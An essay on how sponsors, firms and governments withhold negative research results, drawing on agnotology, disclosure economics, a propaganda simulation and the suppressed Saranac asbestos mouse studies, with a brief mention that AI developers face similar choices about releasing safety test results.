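# How withholding negative results keeps technical fields ignorant

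## How withholding results produces ignorance

Withholding a negative result means knowingly keeping a finding from people who would use it. The holder may be a company, the sponsor of a study, a government agency or a single scientist. A result is "negative" here if it is unwelcome to the holder, such as a trial in which a drug did nothing or a safety test that a product failed. When it is withheld, patients, workers, customers, regulators and other researchers go on acting on the evidence they have, usually with no sign that some is missing. The documented cases come from asbestos, tobacco, medicine, chemicals, aircraft and social media. Developers of artificial intelligence, who test their own models for dangerous behaviour, now face the same choice about what to release.

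Withholding results is a subject of agnotology, the study of how ignorance comes about and persists. The historian of science Robert Proctor got the name from the linguist Iain Boal, as Proctor recounts in *Agnotology in Action*, his conversation with the historian of physics Peter Galison. Proctor's opening chapter in *Agnotology* (Proctor and Schiebinger, 2008) sorts ignorance into three kinds.

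Ignorance as a native state is what is not yet known, the gap that a grant application promises to fill. Ignorance as selective choice arises because studying one thing means not studying another. In Proctor's example, European ships on colonial voyages brought home the potato, and quinine against malaria, but not the plants that women in the colonies used to end pregnancies. Perhaps nobody decided to suppress that knowledge; European governments wanted larger populations and had no interest in it. Ignorance as a strategic ploy is ignorance that people create deliberately, and Proctor includes trade secrets, military classification and the tobacco industry's campaigns in this category.

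Withholding results is a strategic ploy that takes little effort. Proctor notes that once people have made something unknown, it often stays unknown without further work, so whoever withholds a study may not have to do anything else to keep its results unknown.

### Doubt, neglect and the file drawer

Withholding results is different from spreading doubt about published findings, though the two are easily confused. Fernández Pinto's *To Know or Better Not to* divides the American tobacco industry's campaign into five strategies: stressing scientific uncertainty, funding friendly research, recruiting eminent scientists, building an echo chamber and attacking unfavourable studies. A firm could use all five without keeping any findings secret, but it would need a lot of money. According to Galison and Proctor, $450 million passed through one industry body, the Council for Tobacco Research, between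 1954 and the 1990s.

A doubt campaign creates controversy where the evidence warrants agreement, while withholding results tends to create agreement that the full evidence would call into question. The philosopher Martin Carrier makes this point in his chapter of Kourany and Carrier (2020), *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, using the painkiller Vioxx as his example. In the early 2000s the medical profession accepted the drug more or less unanimously, because the suppression of clinical data on its side effects left doctors nothing to dispute.

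Never studying a question differs from withholding a result, since there is no result to withhold. Sometimes the cause is neglect, but according to Proctor, many companies cultivate ignorance as a kind of insurance, on the theory that what they don't know can't hurt them. A company that never tested for harm can truthfully say that it has no evidence of it.

The "file drawer" refers to results that stay unpublished, without any intent to deceive, because nobody wrote them up or no journal would accept them. Outsiders cannot tell a trial in a file drawer from one that a sponsor has buried, because they see no paper in either case, and the damage to readers is the same. The reason a trial went unpublished, if it was recorded at all, is in somebody's correspondence.

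### Null and adverse results

There are two kinds of negative result, and withholding them misleads readers in different ways. A null result is a finding that a treatment, method or product has no detectable effect. Without null results, readers overestimate the benefit, and other researchers may spend years repeating work that has already failed. Carrier gives the example of the influenza drug Tamiflu, which most people thought worked well until reviewers in the early 2010s went back to the original trial figures and found that the manufacturer had grossly overstated its usefulness. An adverse result is a finding that a product or system is harmful, unsafe or worse than claimed. Without adverse results, readers see no evidence of risk and tend to assume there is none. A single adverse result can be enough to change a careful person's decision, whereas null results matter mostly when there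 are many of them.

How much a published success means depends on how many trials were run. Suppose a sponsor pays for twenty trials of a treatment that does nothing, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing it as effective. The expected number of false successes is 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If exactly one trial passes and the sponsor publishes only that one, the benefit in the paper is pure noise, even though the team ran the trial honestly and got its statistics right. The benefit will also look substantial, because an estimate has to lie at least 1.64 standard errors above zero to pass.

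Three readers of the same honest paper can draw different conclusions from the success it reports, depending on what they know about other trials. Suppose each trial has an 80 per cent chance of success if the treatment works and a 5 per cent chance if it is useless. A reader who thinks that only one trial took place will consider the success 0.80 / 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't, so their confidence that it works rises from 50 to about 94 per cent. A second reader knows that the sponsor ran twenty trials and would publish one success if any turned up. At least one success was nearly certain with a working treatment and 64 per cent likely with a useless one, so the evidence favours the treatment by only about 1.6 to 1, and this reader's confidence rises from 50 to 61 per cent. A third reader, who sees all twenty results, can be practically certain that the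 treatment does not work well enough to succeed in 80 per cent of trials.

Few real records are this lopsided, but the tilt is real enough that researchers have measured it, notably for antidepressants.

### The routes by which results go missing

A result can go missing at any stage of a study, even before it begins. A firm with a specific reason to expect bad news can choose not to run the test. This isn't strictly withholding, since no result exists yet, but it serves the same purpose and often happens in companies that also withhold results. A sponsor can also end a study early because the interim figures look bad, then treat the unfinished work as if it had produced no result.

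If the study does finish, its owner can still withhold the results. A contract can give the sponsor the data and a veto over publication, so that the scientists who did the work are not allowed to talk about it. A company that runs its own laboratories can keep the report in-house without such a contract. It can also have its lawyers commission the research and then claim legal privilege, the rule that shields communications between lawyer and client from a court's demand for documents.

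A sponsor expected to publish an unfavourable trial can leave it unpublished, or present it as a success by emphasising a secondary measure that happened to come out well. If the sponsor still publishes its favourable trials, the outcome is selective publication. A firm with a legal duty to report a result can fail to tell the regulator, which matters a great deal when the regulator relies on the firm's own tests and has nothing to check them against. Delay is the mildest method, but it can be as effective as permanent silence if the product has sold, or the official has decided, by the time the result appears. Redaction, the removal of passages from a report before publication, at least lets readers see that something is missing when the gaps are marked.

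### The problem of proof

Outsiders can sometimes establish that a result existed, but it is much harder to show why nobody released it. Galison and Proctor observe that no single paper reveals the intent behind the tobacco industry's research funding. That intent is visible only in the papers taken together and in the industry's own secret documents, which are available because a 1998 legal settlement required tens of millions of them to be put online. Few industries have been forced to make a similar disclosure.

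The known cases are therefore a biased sample. A case surfaces only if somebody writes down something incriminating, somebody keeps it, and a court or an insider makes it public. This favours large harms with identifiable victims who can sue, in countries whose courts can compel disclosure. Withholding that succeeded completely is absent from the record. The cases can show how people withhold results, but they are close to useless for estimating how often. Incriminating records may also be getting rarer. Proctor reports that after 1998 many companies revised their rules on keeping documents and began deleting e-mail, though plaintiffs have sometimes used missing records against the company that lost them.

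Carrier also worries that manufactured ignorance is hard to tell from honest dissent, because intentions are hard to establish and each side can accuse the other of bad ones. Climate scientists say that their opponents serve a free-market agenda, and the opponents answer that climate scientists and renewable-energy companies profit from the alarm. The dispute over bisphenol A, an ingredient of many plastics, followed the same pattern. Publicly funded studies found effects at low doses, while industry-funded studies did not. Frederick vom Saal, a critic of the substance, pointed out that the industry studies used a strain of rat rather insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. George Gray and colleagues, funded by the American Plastics Council, replied that theirs was a standard commercial strain, that vom Saal's home-bred animals might be oversensitive, and that nobody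 could check because the strain no longer existed. Trying to punish bad faith in such a dispute risks silencing an honest minority.

Carrier therefore proposes a test that leaves out motives. It compares what a study's design could detect with what its authors conclude from it. *Agnotological Challenges* (Carrier 2017) summarises this proposal under the name "false advertising". An experiment on insensitive rats helps guard against banning bisphenol A by mistake, but it is poor evidence that the substance is safe, and the industry offered it as evidence of safety. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner had proposed a different test that also leaves out motives, based on whether a breach of research standards shifts the risk of error from producers to the public. Carrier thinks their test also implicates people who acted in good faith. He cites the swine flu epidemic of 2009–2010, when the authorities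 approved two vaccines in Europe after reduced testing and the German government took over most of the manufacturers' liability. These decisions moved risk onto the public, but they were made in good faith.

The false-advertising test works on withheld results only after they come out, as with Vioxx and Tamiflu, because outsiders cannot compare a claim with data they have never seen. But proving that results were withheld depends on plainer facts than proving that research was slanted: who had the result, from what date, and whom they did not tell. Showing that a company withheld a study of bisphenol A, for example, does not require settling whether the chemical is safe.

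Companies are far from the only ones that withhold results. Academics leave null results unwritten because a null result does little for a career. A campaign group that commissions tests on a pesticide has the same reason to withhold a finding of no harm as the manufacturer has to withhold a finding of harm. Governments withhold results too. Proctor writes that military-sponsored research in the 1940s led to early predictions of global warming, which secrecy kept out of open discussion. Disclosure rules can also apply to only one side. Proctor describes how Philip Morris pushed through two American laws around 1999 that gave outsiders access to the raw data of publicly funded research, while the company's own research remained closed.

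### Three defences of withholding

People who hold back results usually say that they are protecting a trade secret, that the result is unsound, or that the details are dangerous, and each of these reasons is sometimes valid.

Trade-secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret, provided that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and rivals cannot easily work it out. Read literally, this covers adverse results, since a company can profit from a harmful product for as long as buyers don't know about the harm. But the law is meant to protect investment from competitors who would copy it. That purpose is hard to extend to a failed safety test, where secrecy keeps customers ignorant.

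The second defence is that the study was so small or badly designed that releasing it would mislead people. This is true of some studies. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported high rates of cancer in rats that had eaten genetically modified maize treated with the weedkiller Roundup. Critics objected that this strain of rat was prone to cancer anyway and that the standard protocol for cancer studies required groups five times as large. The journal's editor found no fraud but retracted the paper against the authors' will, and a much altered version appeared elsewhere in 2014. Carrier, who describes Séralini as a long-standing opponent of such crops, counts the original as false advertising. But critics could make their case because the paper had been published. A sponsor that withholds its own study as unsound has an interest in that judgement, and readers would want to know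 whether it has ever withheld a favourable study with the same faults.

The argument that some details are too dangerous to publish is strongest where publication would hand somebody a weapon, and the state uses it most. *Removing Knowledge* (Galison, 2004) describes how this works in the United States. Even before the country entered the Second World War, nuclear physicists had agreed among themselves to stop publishing on fission. Galison says the ban immediately hampered German scientists, who spent the war trying to slow neutrons with heavy water when graphite would have worked far better. Under the Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone writes it down, without an official's decision. Outside the nuclear field, about four thousand officials could create new secrets in 2001, and any document that drew on one was classified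 too. There were some 260,000 original classifications that year and almost 33 million derivative ones. Galison estimates that the classified literature was five to ten times the size of the open literature in libraries.

Galison says in Galison and Proctor that some research, such as recipes for nerve gas, should stay secret, but he objects to the extent and cost of secrecy. Billions of dollars went into projects such as the atomic aeroplane and the X-ray laser, which he argues could not have survived open review. Magnetic stripes on the seafloor, useful for finding submarines, also stayed classified until the 1950s. Proctor thinks geologists could otherwise have accepted continental drift years sooner.

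Whether the defence covers a negative result depends on whether the holder can separate the finding from the dangerous detail. Often this seems feasible, since one can report that a safeguard failed without explaining how to defeat it. In 1979 the American government released a one-sentence account of how a hydrogen bomb ignites and classified any elaboration of it. Yet until 1955 the same government had kept even the price of enriched uranium secret, presumably, Galison suggests, because people could infer something about the process from it. Other findings are hard to separate from the detail. When the Rotterdam biologist Ron Fouchier made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air, in 2011, vaccine developers wanted to know the same mutations that might help a terrorist. According to Kourany and Carrier, the Dutch government treated his manuscript as an export of dual-use goods,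 and *Science* published it only after a considerable delay, once he had obtained a licence.

Withholding results can also reveal what it is meant to protect. In Galison and Cohen's interview *Peter Galison*, Galison points out that once physicists had banned fission papers, the Germans could learn a lot just from noticing that the papers had stopped.

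## Why silence is rarely read as bad news

An enemy can learn something from the absence of papers on fission, and customers should likewise learn something from the absence of a safety test. Around 1980 economists worked out what customers should infer, in what is called the unravelling argument. A firm with a good result will publish it, so customers should take silence as a sign of a bad one, which gives even a firm with a mediocre result a reason to publish. This seemed to leave little room for withholding. The logic is sound, but its assumptions seldom all hold at once, and when a firm withholds a result successfully, it is usually because one of them has failed.

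### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes the argument for a monopolist whose customers will never buy from him again, since that seller has the most to gain from misleading them. Paul Milgrom published a version the same year. In Grossman's example, the monopolist sells boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. He knows the number and cannot lie about it, but he can be vague or say nothing. A buyer who hears that a box holds at least six apples should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by saying seven. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, so he states the exact number.

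Buyers can reach the same point in stages, even if they begin without any suspicion. Suppose that each firm has tested its product, that quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay one dollar for each point of quality they expect. If no firm published its result, every product would sell for $50. Firms with results above 50 would therefore publish. Only firms below 50 would still be silent, so buyers would cut their offer for a silent firm's product to $25, and firms between 25 and 50 would publish too. The offer would keep halving until only a firm with a result of zero had nothing to gain by publishing.

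Silence reveals a bad result only if buyers know that the firm has a result, publishing it would cost nothing, somebody could check it, and buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If all four conditions hold, a law that forces firms to disclose adds nothing to a law against lying.

Grossman argues that if nobody can check a product's quality directly, the seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Customers should then distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A warranty is little help when a product's harm takes decades to appear or nobody can trace the harm to the product.

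The argument largely holds even when disclosure is costly. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course, covers early-1980s models in which disclosure costs a firm money, either because it must pay for verification or because rivals learn from what it publishes. In the example above, the firm hides any result below twice the cost of disclosure, so if disclosure costs $5, it hides results below $10. A small cost therefore keeps only the worst results hidden, though these are the ones people most need to see.

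### Firms that may have nothing to report

Dropping the assumption that buyers know a result exists does much more to weaken the argument that they will read silence as bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. Releasing it gives nothing away to competitors, so fear of helping them is a poor explanation. In Dye's model, the market cannot be sure that the manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

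The effect is easy to calculate if quality is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Let *p* be the probability that a firm has a result, and let *x* be the level, as a fraction of 100, below which a firm hides it. Some silent firms have no result. They make up a share 1 − *p* of all firms, and their average quality is ½. Other silent firms are hiding a result below *x*. They make up a share *px*, and their average quality is *x*/2. Buyers who cannot tell these firms apart will value a silent firm's product at the average over both groups:

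[(1 − *p*)/2 + *px*²/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *px*]

A firm whose result is exactly *x* gains nothing either way, so this average must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives

*px*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* − (1 − *p*)/2 = 0.

If buyers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a firm has a result, the firm hides any result below about 41. If they are 90 per cent sure, it hides anything below about 24. Even if they are 99 per cent sure, it can still hide anything below about 9.

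Buyers in this model know that when *p* is 0.9, about two thirds of silent firms are hiding a result. The hidden results average 12, yet buyers still pay $24, because the other third of silent firms have products worth 50 on average. A firm that knows its product is worth 5 therefore gets $24 for it. Much of the cost falls on honest firms that never had a result and cannot prove it. Smith adds, citing later work by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, that no other policy of disclosing and withholding would make buyers pay silent firms any less.

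Smith thinks that the model suits drug and biotechnology companies, whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders cannot predict. It fits earnings less well, since a firm almost always knows something about its own earnings. Outsiders also seldom know which tests a developer ran before releasing an AI model. Telling the public that a test took place is therefore useful even if nobody reveals the result, because it raises *p* and makes silence more damaging. The numbers also show how far *p* has to rise before firms disclose the worst results.

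Companies issue gloomy forecasts more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, according to a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma that Smith cites. In these models, managers care only about today's share price, but real managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if they keep quiet.

Penalizing firms for silence can backfire, however. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, considers a seller who owes buyers damages if they discover that he withheld an estimate of the value of what he was selling. He discloses less often as the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. Presumably buyers will pay a silent seller more if they might collect damages. If that is the reason, a fine paid to the state should work better.

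### How people read silence

Unravelling also fails when buyers know that the firm has a result but are too charitable about its silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender held a piece of information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would disclose nearly everything.

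The researchers also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Receivers acted on their own stated beliefs, but many were not sceptical enough. They seem to have misjudged what silence meant, which is harder to correct than carelessness.

Receivers showed this lack of scepticism when they did not get repeated feedback. Such feedback is rare outside a laboratory. A patient who takes a drug, for example, doesn't find out a week later what the manufacturer left out of the leaflet. However, this result comes from a two-player game, and a medicines regulator's staff, who read company submissions for a living, may be much more suspicious.

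A firm can profit from silence even if only some buyers misread it. In the earlier example of products rated from 0 to 100, suppose everyone knows the firm has a result. Half the buyers reason correctly about silence, while the other half assume that a product with no published result is average. If the firm earns the average of what the two groups will pay, silence is worth about $33 to it, so it hides every result below 33, whereas it would hide none if all buyers were fully rational.

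Some customers read nothing into a firm's silence because it has never occurred to them that there was something to test. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose customers include some who know that a product might have an adverse effect and some who have never considered it. The larger the unaware share, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because an announcement would alert them to the possibility. The firm discloses more if it can target its message precisely enough to keep those customers unaware. It could, for example, publish a technical notice that only specialists read and still claim to have been open about the risk.

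### Disclosure duties and the incentive to test

Requiring firms to publish whatever they find, the obvious remedy, makes testing less attractive, and firms can choose not to test. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory, a result they call paradoxical.

When firms don't have to disclose test results, a silent firm may be hiding bad ones, so buyers value its product less. If the state requires disclosure and enforces the rule perfectly, a firm stays silent only if it didn't test, so buyers have no reason to think its product is worse than average.

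In the earlier example, suppose firms have no duty to disclose and half of them have results, so a silent firm's product sells for $41. A firm that tests can publish a good result, or stay silent about a poor one and still get $41. It will take in $59 on average, so it would pay up to about $17 for the test. Under an enforced duty, a firm that doesn't test sells at $50, and a firm that does also gets $50 on average, so a test is worth nothing. Without the duty, each firm that tests also lowers the price that silent firms can get. If nine firms in ten have results, a test is worth about $29 to a firm that has none. If testing is free, all firms end up testing, and by the original unravelling argument they all disclose.

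*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) studies this in a fuller model, where testing costs vary by firm and each firm sets its price after seeing its result. A test is still worth something to a firm that must disclose the result, but less than if the firm could withhold it, so fewer firms test.

Whether voluntary or mandatory disclosure is better for the public depends on what people would do with the information. Bad news stops some customers from buying a product that isn't worth the risk, while good news brings in customers who would otherwise have stayed away. Under voluntary disclosure, firms test more but publish only the good news. Under mandatory disclosure, fewer firms test, but they publish both good and bad news. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better. When voluntary disclosure is better, it is because more safe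 products are shown to be safe, and adverse results still stay hidden. Their basic model also treats the risk as fixed, so it leaves out firms that find a hazard and quietly repair it, which would be another reason to favour voluntary disclosure.

Legal liability only partly resolves the dilemma. If firms must compensate every victim regardless of fault, customers have no reason to care about the risk, and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference to them. Firms still use what they learn, because they build the cost of compensation into their prices. If firms pay only when they have been negligent, they take enough care to escape liability, customers bear the remaining harm, and the dilemma returns. Both results depend on victims being able to identify what injured them and collect compensation, which has not been possible with many slow-acting products.

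A government could avoid the trade-off by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would then be the better rule, but doubt that regulators know enough to choose the tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test how their product withstands a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic, so a manufacturer who suspects that it is can comply with every rule without checking.

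Shavell showed in 1994 that mandatory disclosure gives the best attainable outcome if seller and buyer are equally ignorant before the seller investigates. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) shows that this result no longer holds if the seller knows more from the start, as sellers usually do. A company with a file of complaints from its own workers has some idea of what a study of their health would find. Polinsky and Shavell note that buyers would then treat the decision not to test as a bad sign. This would restore some of the pressure to test, provided buyers know the firm could have run the test and didn't.

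All of this is theory, and we can't tell from it how many tests a given law would discourage. The effect is likely to be small where firms need the results themselves, for instance to get a product to work at all, and larger where a test is useful only for finding harm to others.

The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the ways people and organisations make use of what they don't know, for example to deny liability after a disaster. In the economic models, a firm avoids a test because a bad result would hurt its sales. McGoey's account adds that the firm also benefits at a later inquiry if it can say that nobody knew. This is close to Proctor's idea of ignorance as insurance. McGoey also looks inside the organisation, which the economists treat as a single decision-maker. Managers can avoid asking a question whose answer they half know, and lawyers can steer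 staff away from studying it, as whistleblowers have alleged at Meta.

### Misleading people with honest studies

The discussion so far has covered an audience interpreting one firm's silence about one result. When evidence comes from many small studies by different people, readers may see plenty of it and never notice that some is missing. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulate this situation to find out whether the tobacco industry's methods could have worked even on policy makers who respond sensibly to the evidence they see.

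The scientists in the simulation choose between two actions, which could stand for an old and a new medical treatment. They all know that action A succeeds half the time. Action B is slightly better, but for all they know it could be worse by the same amount. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A, which teaches them nothing new. All of them then use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to revise their confidence in light of their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. A run ends when they are all more than 99 per cent confident in B, or when they have all settled on A.

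Policy makers do no experiments. They start out favouring A, with an average confidence in B of 25 per cent, and update on the results of the scientists they listen to. They also hear from a propagandist, who can reach all of them and wants them to keep favouring A.

The propagandist has two methods. In *biased production*, he runs experiments on B exactly as an honest scientist would, but publishes only the ones in which B did badly and withholds the rest. In *selective sharing*, he does no research. He searches the scientists' results for those in which B happened to do badly and passes them to the policy makers. Every study is genuine, and nobody hides anything from the scientific community.

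With either method, over a wide range of settings, the scientists correctly settled on B while the policy makers became almost certain of A. These results are averages over a thousand runs at each setting, excluding runs in which the scientists got it wrong, which were never more than a tenth of the total.

The propagandist depends on flukes, and small studies produce more of them. Suppose B succeeds 60 per cent of the time. By the binomial formula, about 17 per cent of ten-trial studies will show success in fewer than half their trials, against about 6 per cent of fifty-trial studies. A company that can afford 1,000 trials could run twenty studies of fifty and expect one misleading result, or a hundred studies of ten and expect about seventeen. Weatherall and colleagues consider the extreme case of a thousand studies of one trial each. The company would then publish only the 400 or so failures,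 and B would appear never to work.

A small study moves opinion less than a large one, but several small ones add up. For a reader weighing a 60 per cent success rate against a 40 per cent one, a study with four successes in ten favours A by 2.25 to 1. One such study lowers a policy maker's confidence in B from 25 per cent to 13, and a second lowers it to 6. About two dozen ordinary ten-trial studies would be needed to cancel the company's seventeen. If the company had run fifty-trial studies, one ordinary study of the same size would more than cancel its single fluke.

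Withholding therefore works best where the true effect is small and the data are noisy, as they often are in research on human bodies. Policy makers are harder to mislead if they listen to more scientists. A larger scientific community helps against biased production, because the extra scientists publish honest work that dilutes the company's. But it often makes selective sharing more misleading, because more scientists produce more chance findings to choose from, while a busy official still listens to only as many scientists as before.

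Long scientific debates can also help the propagandist. Earlier work with this type of model had found that a community whose members share results slowly is less likely to rush to the wrong conclusion. Weatherall and colleagues find that when the propagandist influences policy makers more than the scientists do, each extra round of debate moves policy makers further from the truth. In that case, the slow deliberation that helps scientists avoid mistakes may harm everyone who depends on them.

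In many of the settings studied, selectively sharing other people's research works better for a company than producing biased research of its own. It is also harder to detect, and it is cheaper because the company does not have to pay for research that might turn out the wrong way. Nobody can dismiss the shared studies because of who funded them. But sharing other people's flukes does nothing about a damaging study in the company's own files, which the company still has to withhold.

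People who don't mean to mislead can have a milder version of a propagandist's effect. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial subjects in a balanced way. In their model, Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. Policy makers still approached the truth, but more slowly than if the journalist had reported everything, and often more slowly than if he had picked two results at random. Leaving negative results unpublished also skews the evidence, and it gives a propagandist material, because scientists under pressure to publish often run many small studies instead of one large one. Weatherall and colleagues would prefer that funders pay for a few big studies, or that scientists pool their small ones before publishing.

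The policy makers in the simulation take every study at face value, without asking how it reached them or what else the sender might have. They infer nothing from what a sender leaves out, whereas Grossman's apple buyers assume the worst of a seller who says too little. Real officials fall somewhere in between, and they can learn to discount a source that always reports the same thing. Weatherall and colleagues think this is worth studying, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources leave a community permanently divided.

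The model also assumes that independent scientists receive no industry money. In practice, a sponsor can find researchers whose usual methods favour its product and pay them to do more of the same. Holman and Bruner call this industrial selection. Their example is a class of heart drugs. Industry funded studies that measured whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and these studies found them highly successful. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them.

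Finally, the simulation concerns a question that only many noisy trials can settle. It describes null results and small effects well, but it applies less to a brake that fails on the test track. If other people are testing the same brake, nobody can hide that failure behind chance successes for long. If only the manufacturer tests it, the situation is again the one Dye described, and much depends on whether anyone outside knows the test took place.

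## Asbestos and sugar research owned by its sponsors

Leroy Gardner, director of the Saranac Laboratory in New York State, published his first paper on testing asbestos on animals in 1931, so anyone who followed research on dust diseases in the 1940s could have known about the work. Very few people knew that he had since found tumours in mice. Asbestos companies were paying for the research, and Gardner did not have their permission to publish it, according to *Chronology of Asbestos Cancer Discoveries* (Schepers, 1995). Schepers, who later ran the laboratory, is the main witness to what happened to the finding.

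### The contract and the mice

The companies agreed to fund Gardner's experiments in November 1936. According to the most detailed account of the terms, The History of Asbestos Podcast's *The Saranac Coverup*, nine firms would pay about $5,000 a year, the results would be the "property of those advancing the required funds", and they would be published only if the sponsors thought it desirable. The podcast is a weak source, because its sponsor is a law firm that represents asbestos victims and its writer used an AI model. But the judges in *Dukes v. Pneumo Abex*, a 2008 appeal in Illinois, also described a 1936 agreement that left decisions about publication to the companies. In 1948 the president of one sponsor, Keasbey & Mattison, also wrote that the laboratory's report belonged to those who had advanced the money.

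Gardner was studying asbestosis, lung scarring caused by asbestos dust, and had not set out to look for cancer. His mice inhaled long fibres of chrysotile, the most common commercial form of asbestos, for up to two years. His notes cover 11 of the mice, and he judged that nine (81.8 per cent) had tumours. The podcast's count is eight mice with lung tumours, perhaps because the growth in one mouse seemed to have started in the tissue between the lungs.

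The notes, which Schepers prints, are more mixed than the percentage suggests. One mouse had a large cancer that had replaced a lobe of its lung and spread to the liver and spleen, and another had tumour masses throughout its abdomen. But in three mice the only tumour was a small adenoma, a benign growth, and Gardner put question marks against two other diagnoses. Schepers says most of the tumours were truly malignant, but the notes don't support so strong a claim, and the slides that could settle the matter have disappeared.

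The group had only eleven mice, but the main problem was that Gardner had no control group living alongside it in clean air. According to the podcast, about 19 per cent of Saranac mice that breathed other dusts developed tumours. (It also claims that the asbestos mice had sixteen times the usual rate, but the podcast's own figures give a ratio of about four, and Schepers gives six.) If the true rate was 19 per cent, nine or more of eleven mice would develop tumours about one time in 80,000. But Gardner came to suspect that his strain was prone to cancer. If 60 per cent of these mice would have developed tumours anyway, nine or more of eleven would do so about one time in eight.

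Gardner saw the weakness himself. According to The History of Asbestos Podcast, in February 1943 he advised Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer of the asbestos company Johns-Manville, to leave the cancer finding out of the current report until he could repeat the experiment, which would take two or three years. This is one of the podcast's more believable claims because it helps the companies. Gardner then asked the National Cancer Institute for $10,000 to run the experiment on 500 mice bred to resist cancer. A committee turned him down in January 1944 on the grounds that the 81.8 per cent figure was meaningless without genetic controls. That criticism of the old experiment was fair, but it was an odd reason to refuse the new one. Gardner died in October 1946 without repeating the experiment.

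P. E. Enterline argued in 1993 that Gardner's application showed he did not believe his own finding. Schepers replied that, by this logic, every scientist who starts a new study rejects the findings of the last one. Gardner may well have thought that asbestos caused the tumours and still wanted controls before he said so in print.

### Removing the cancer findings

Gardner left a long manuscript on asbestos. The laboratory's interim medical director sent it to Kenneth Lynch, a pathologist who had reported one of the first American cases of lung cancer with asbestosis. Lynch recommended publishing it without changes. The laboratory's board had set aside money to print it as a memorial.

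The sponsors wanted the cancer findings removed. According to the podcast, they voted in January 1947 to exclude anything "objectionable", which meant any link between asbestos and cancer. Their letters show that they were still seeking cuts in October 1948, when the president of Keasbey & Mattison, who had a new draft, told Brown that the tumour experiments were inconclusive and that the whole paragraph on them should be removed. According to the account in *Dukes v. Pneumo Abex*, the companies forced the laboratory to remove the references to cancer and tumours before publication.

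Arthur Vorwald, Gardner's successor, published the work with two colleagues in 1951. Schepers recognised Gardner's descriptions in it, copied almost word for word but with the mouse cancers left out. Vorwald and his colleagues nevertheless called the paper a complete survey of the laboratory's asbestos experiments. In their draft of June 1950, they accurately reported that asbestos had not scarred the lungs of white mice, which would have reassured readers.

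It was reasonable to call a result from eleven mice without controls "inconclusive." That would have justified printing it with a warning, or holding it back until the repeat was done, as Gardner had proposed, but not calling a paper complete without it.

The repeat eventually took place, partly because of Schepers. The South African government was considering compensation for asbestos workers with cancer, and in 1949 it sent him to find out whether chrysotile caused the disease. It already knew that two other forms of asbestos did. At Saranac he found Gardner's mouse slides and a file on eleven Quebec asbestos workers. Nine had lung cancer and two had mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. The Quebec mining association's lawyer had brought the case materials to Gardner in confidence. When Schepers mentioned the cases in Quebec, two of the industry's doctors were astonished.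 They knew of only six lung cancers because they looked after current employees, while the lawyer had been collecting cases among retired men.

When Schepers returned to Saranac, he found that somebody had taken the slides of the cancerous mice from the files, and Vorwald rebuked him for talking. Brown asked Schepers to withdraw his report to the South African government and, when he refused, flew to South Africa to try to get it back. Schepers admits that he then kept quiet in the United States.

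In 1951 Vorwald started the experiment that Gardner had designed, using mice that were not prone to cancer. He kept 179 mice in chrysotile dust, at about the concentration then considered acceptable for workers, and 181 in clean air. After 14 months, 9.5 per cent of the exposed mice (about 17) and 5.5 per cent of the controls (about 10) had tumours, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the time all the mice had died, the laboratory's statistician put the risk for the exposed mice at 5.7 times that of the controls. Vorwald had left with the slides and never published, although Schepers urged him to and believed that the contract no longer bound him.

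If those figures are right, withholding the second experiment was worse than withholding the first, because the sponsors could no longer object that there were no controls. But we have only Schepers's word for the figures. He was writing forty years later, without the slides, and as director he had himself sent the results to the sponsors instead of a journal. He also misremembers a British report as having 230 cancers in asbestos workers, when it had 31 in 235 post-mortems.

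The story became public mainly through lawsuits, which began in the 1970s and gave victims' lawyers access to company files. Lilienfeld (1991) concluded in *The silence* that the industry and many of its insurers had systematically developed and then suppressed evidence that asbestos causes cancer. The 81.8 per cent figure was in print by 1993, fifty years after Gardner reported it to Johns-Manville, and his notes were published in 1995.

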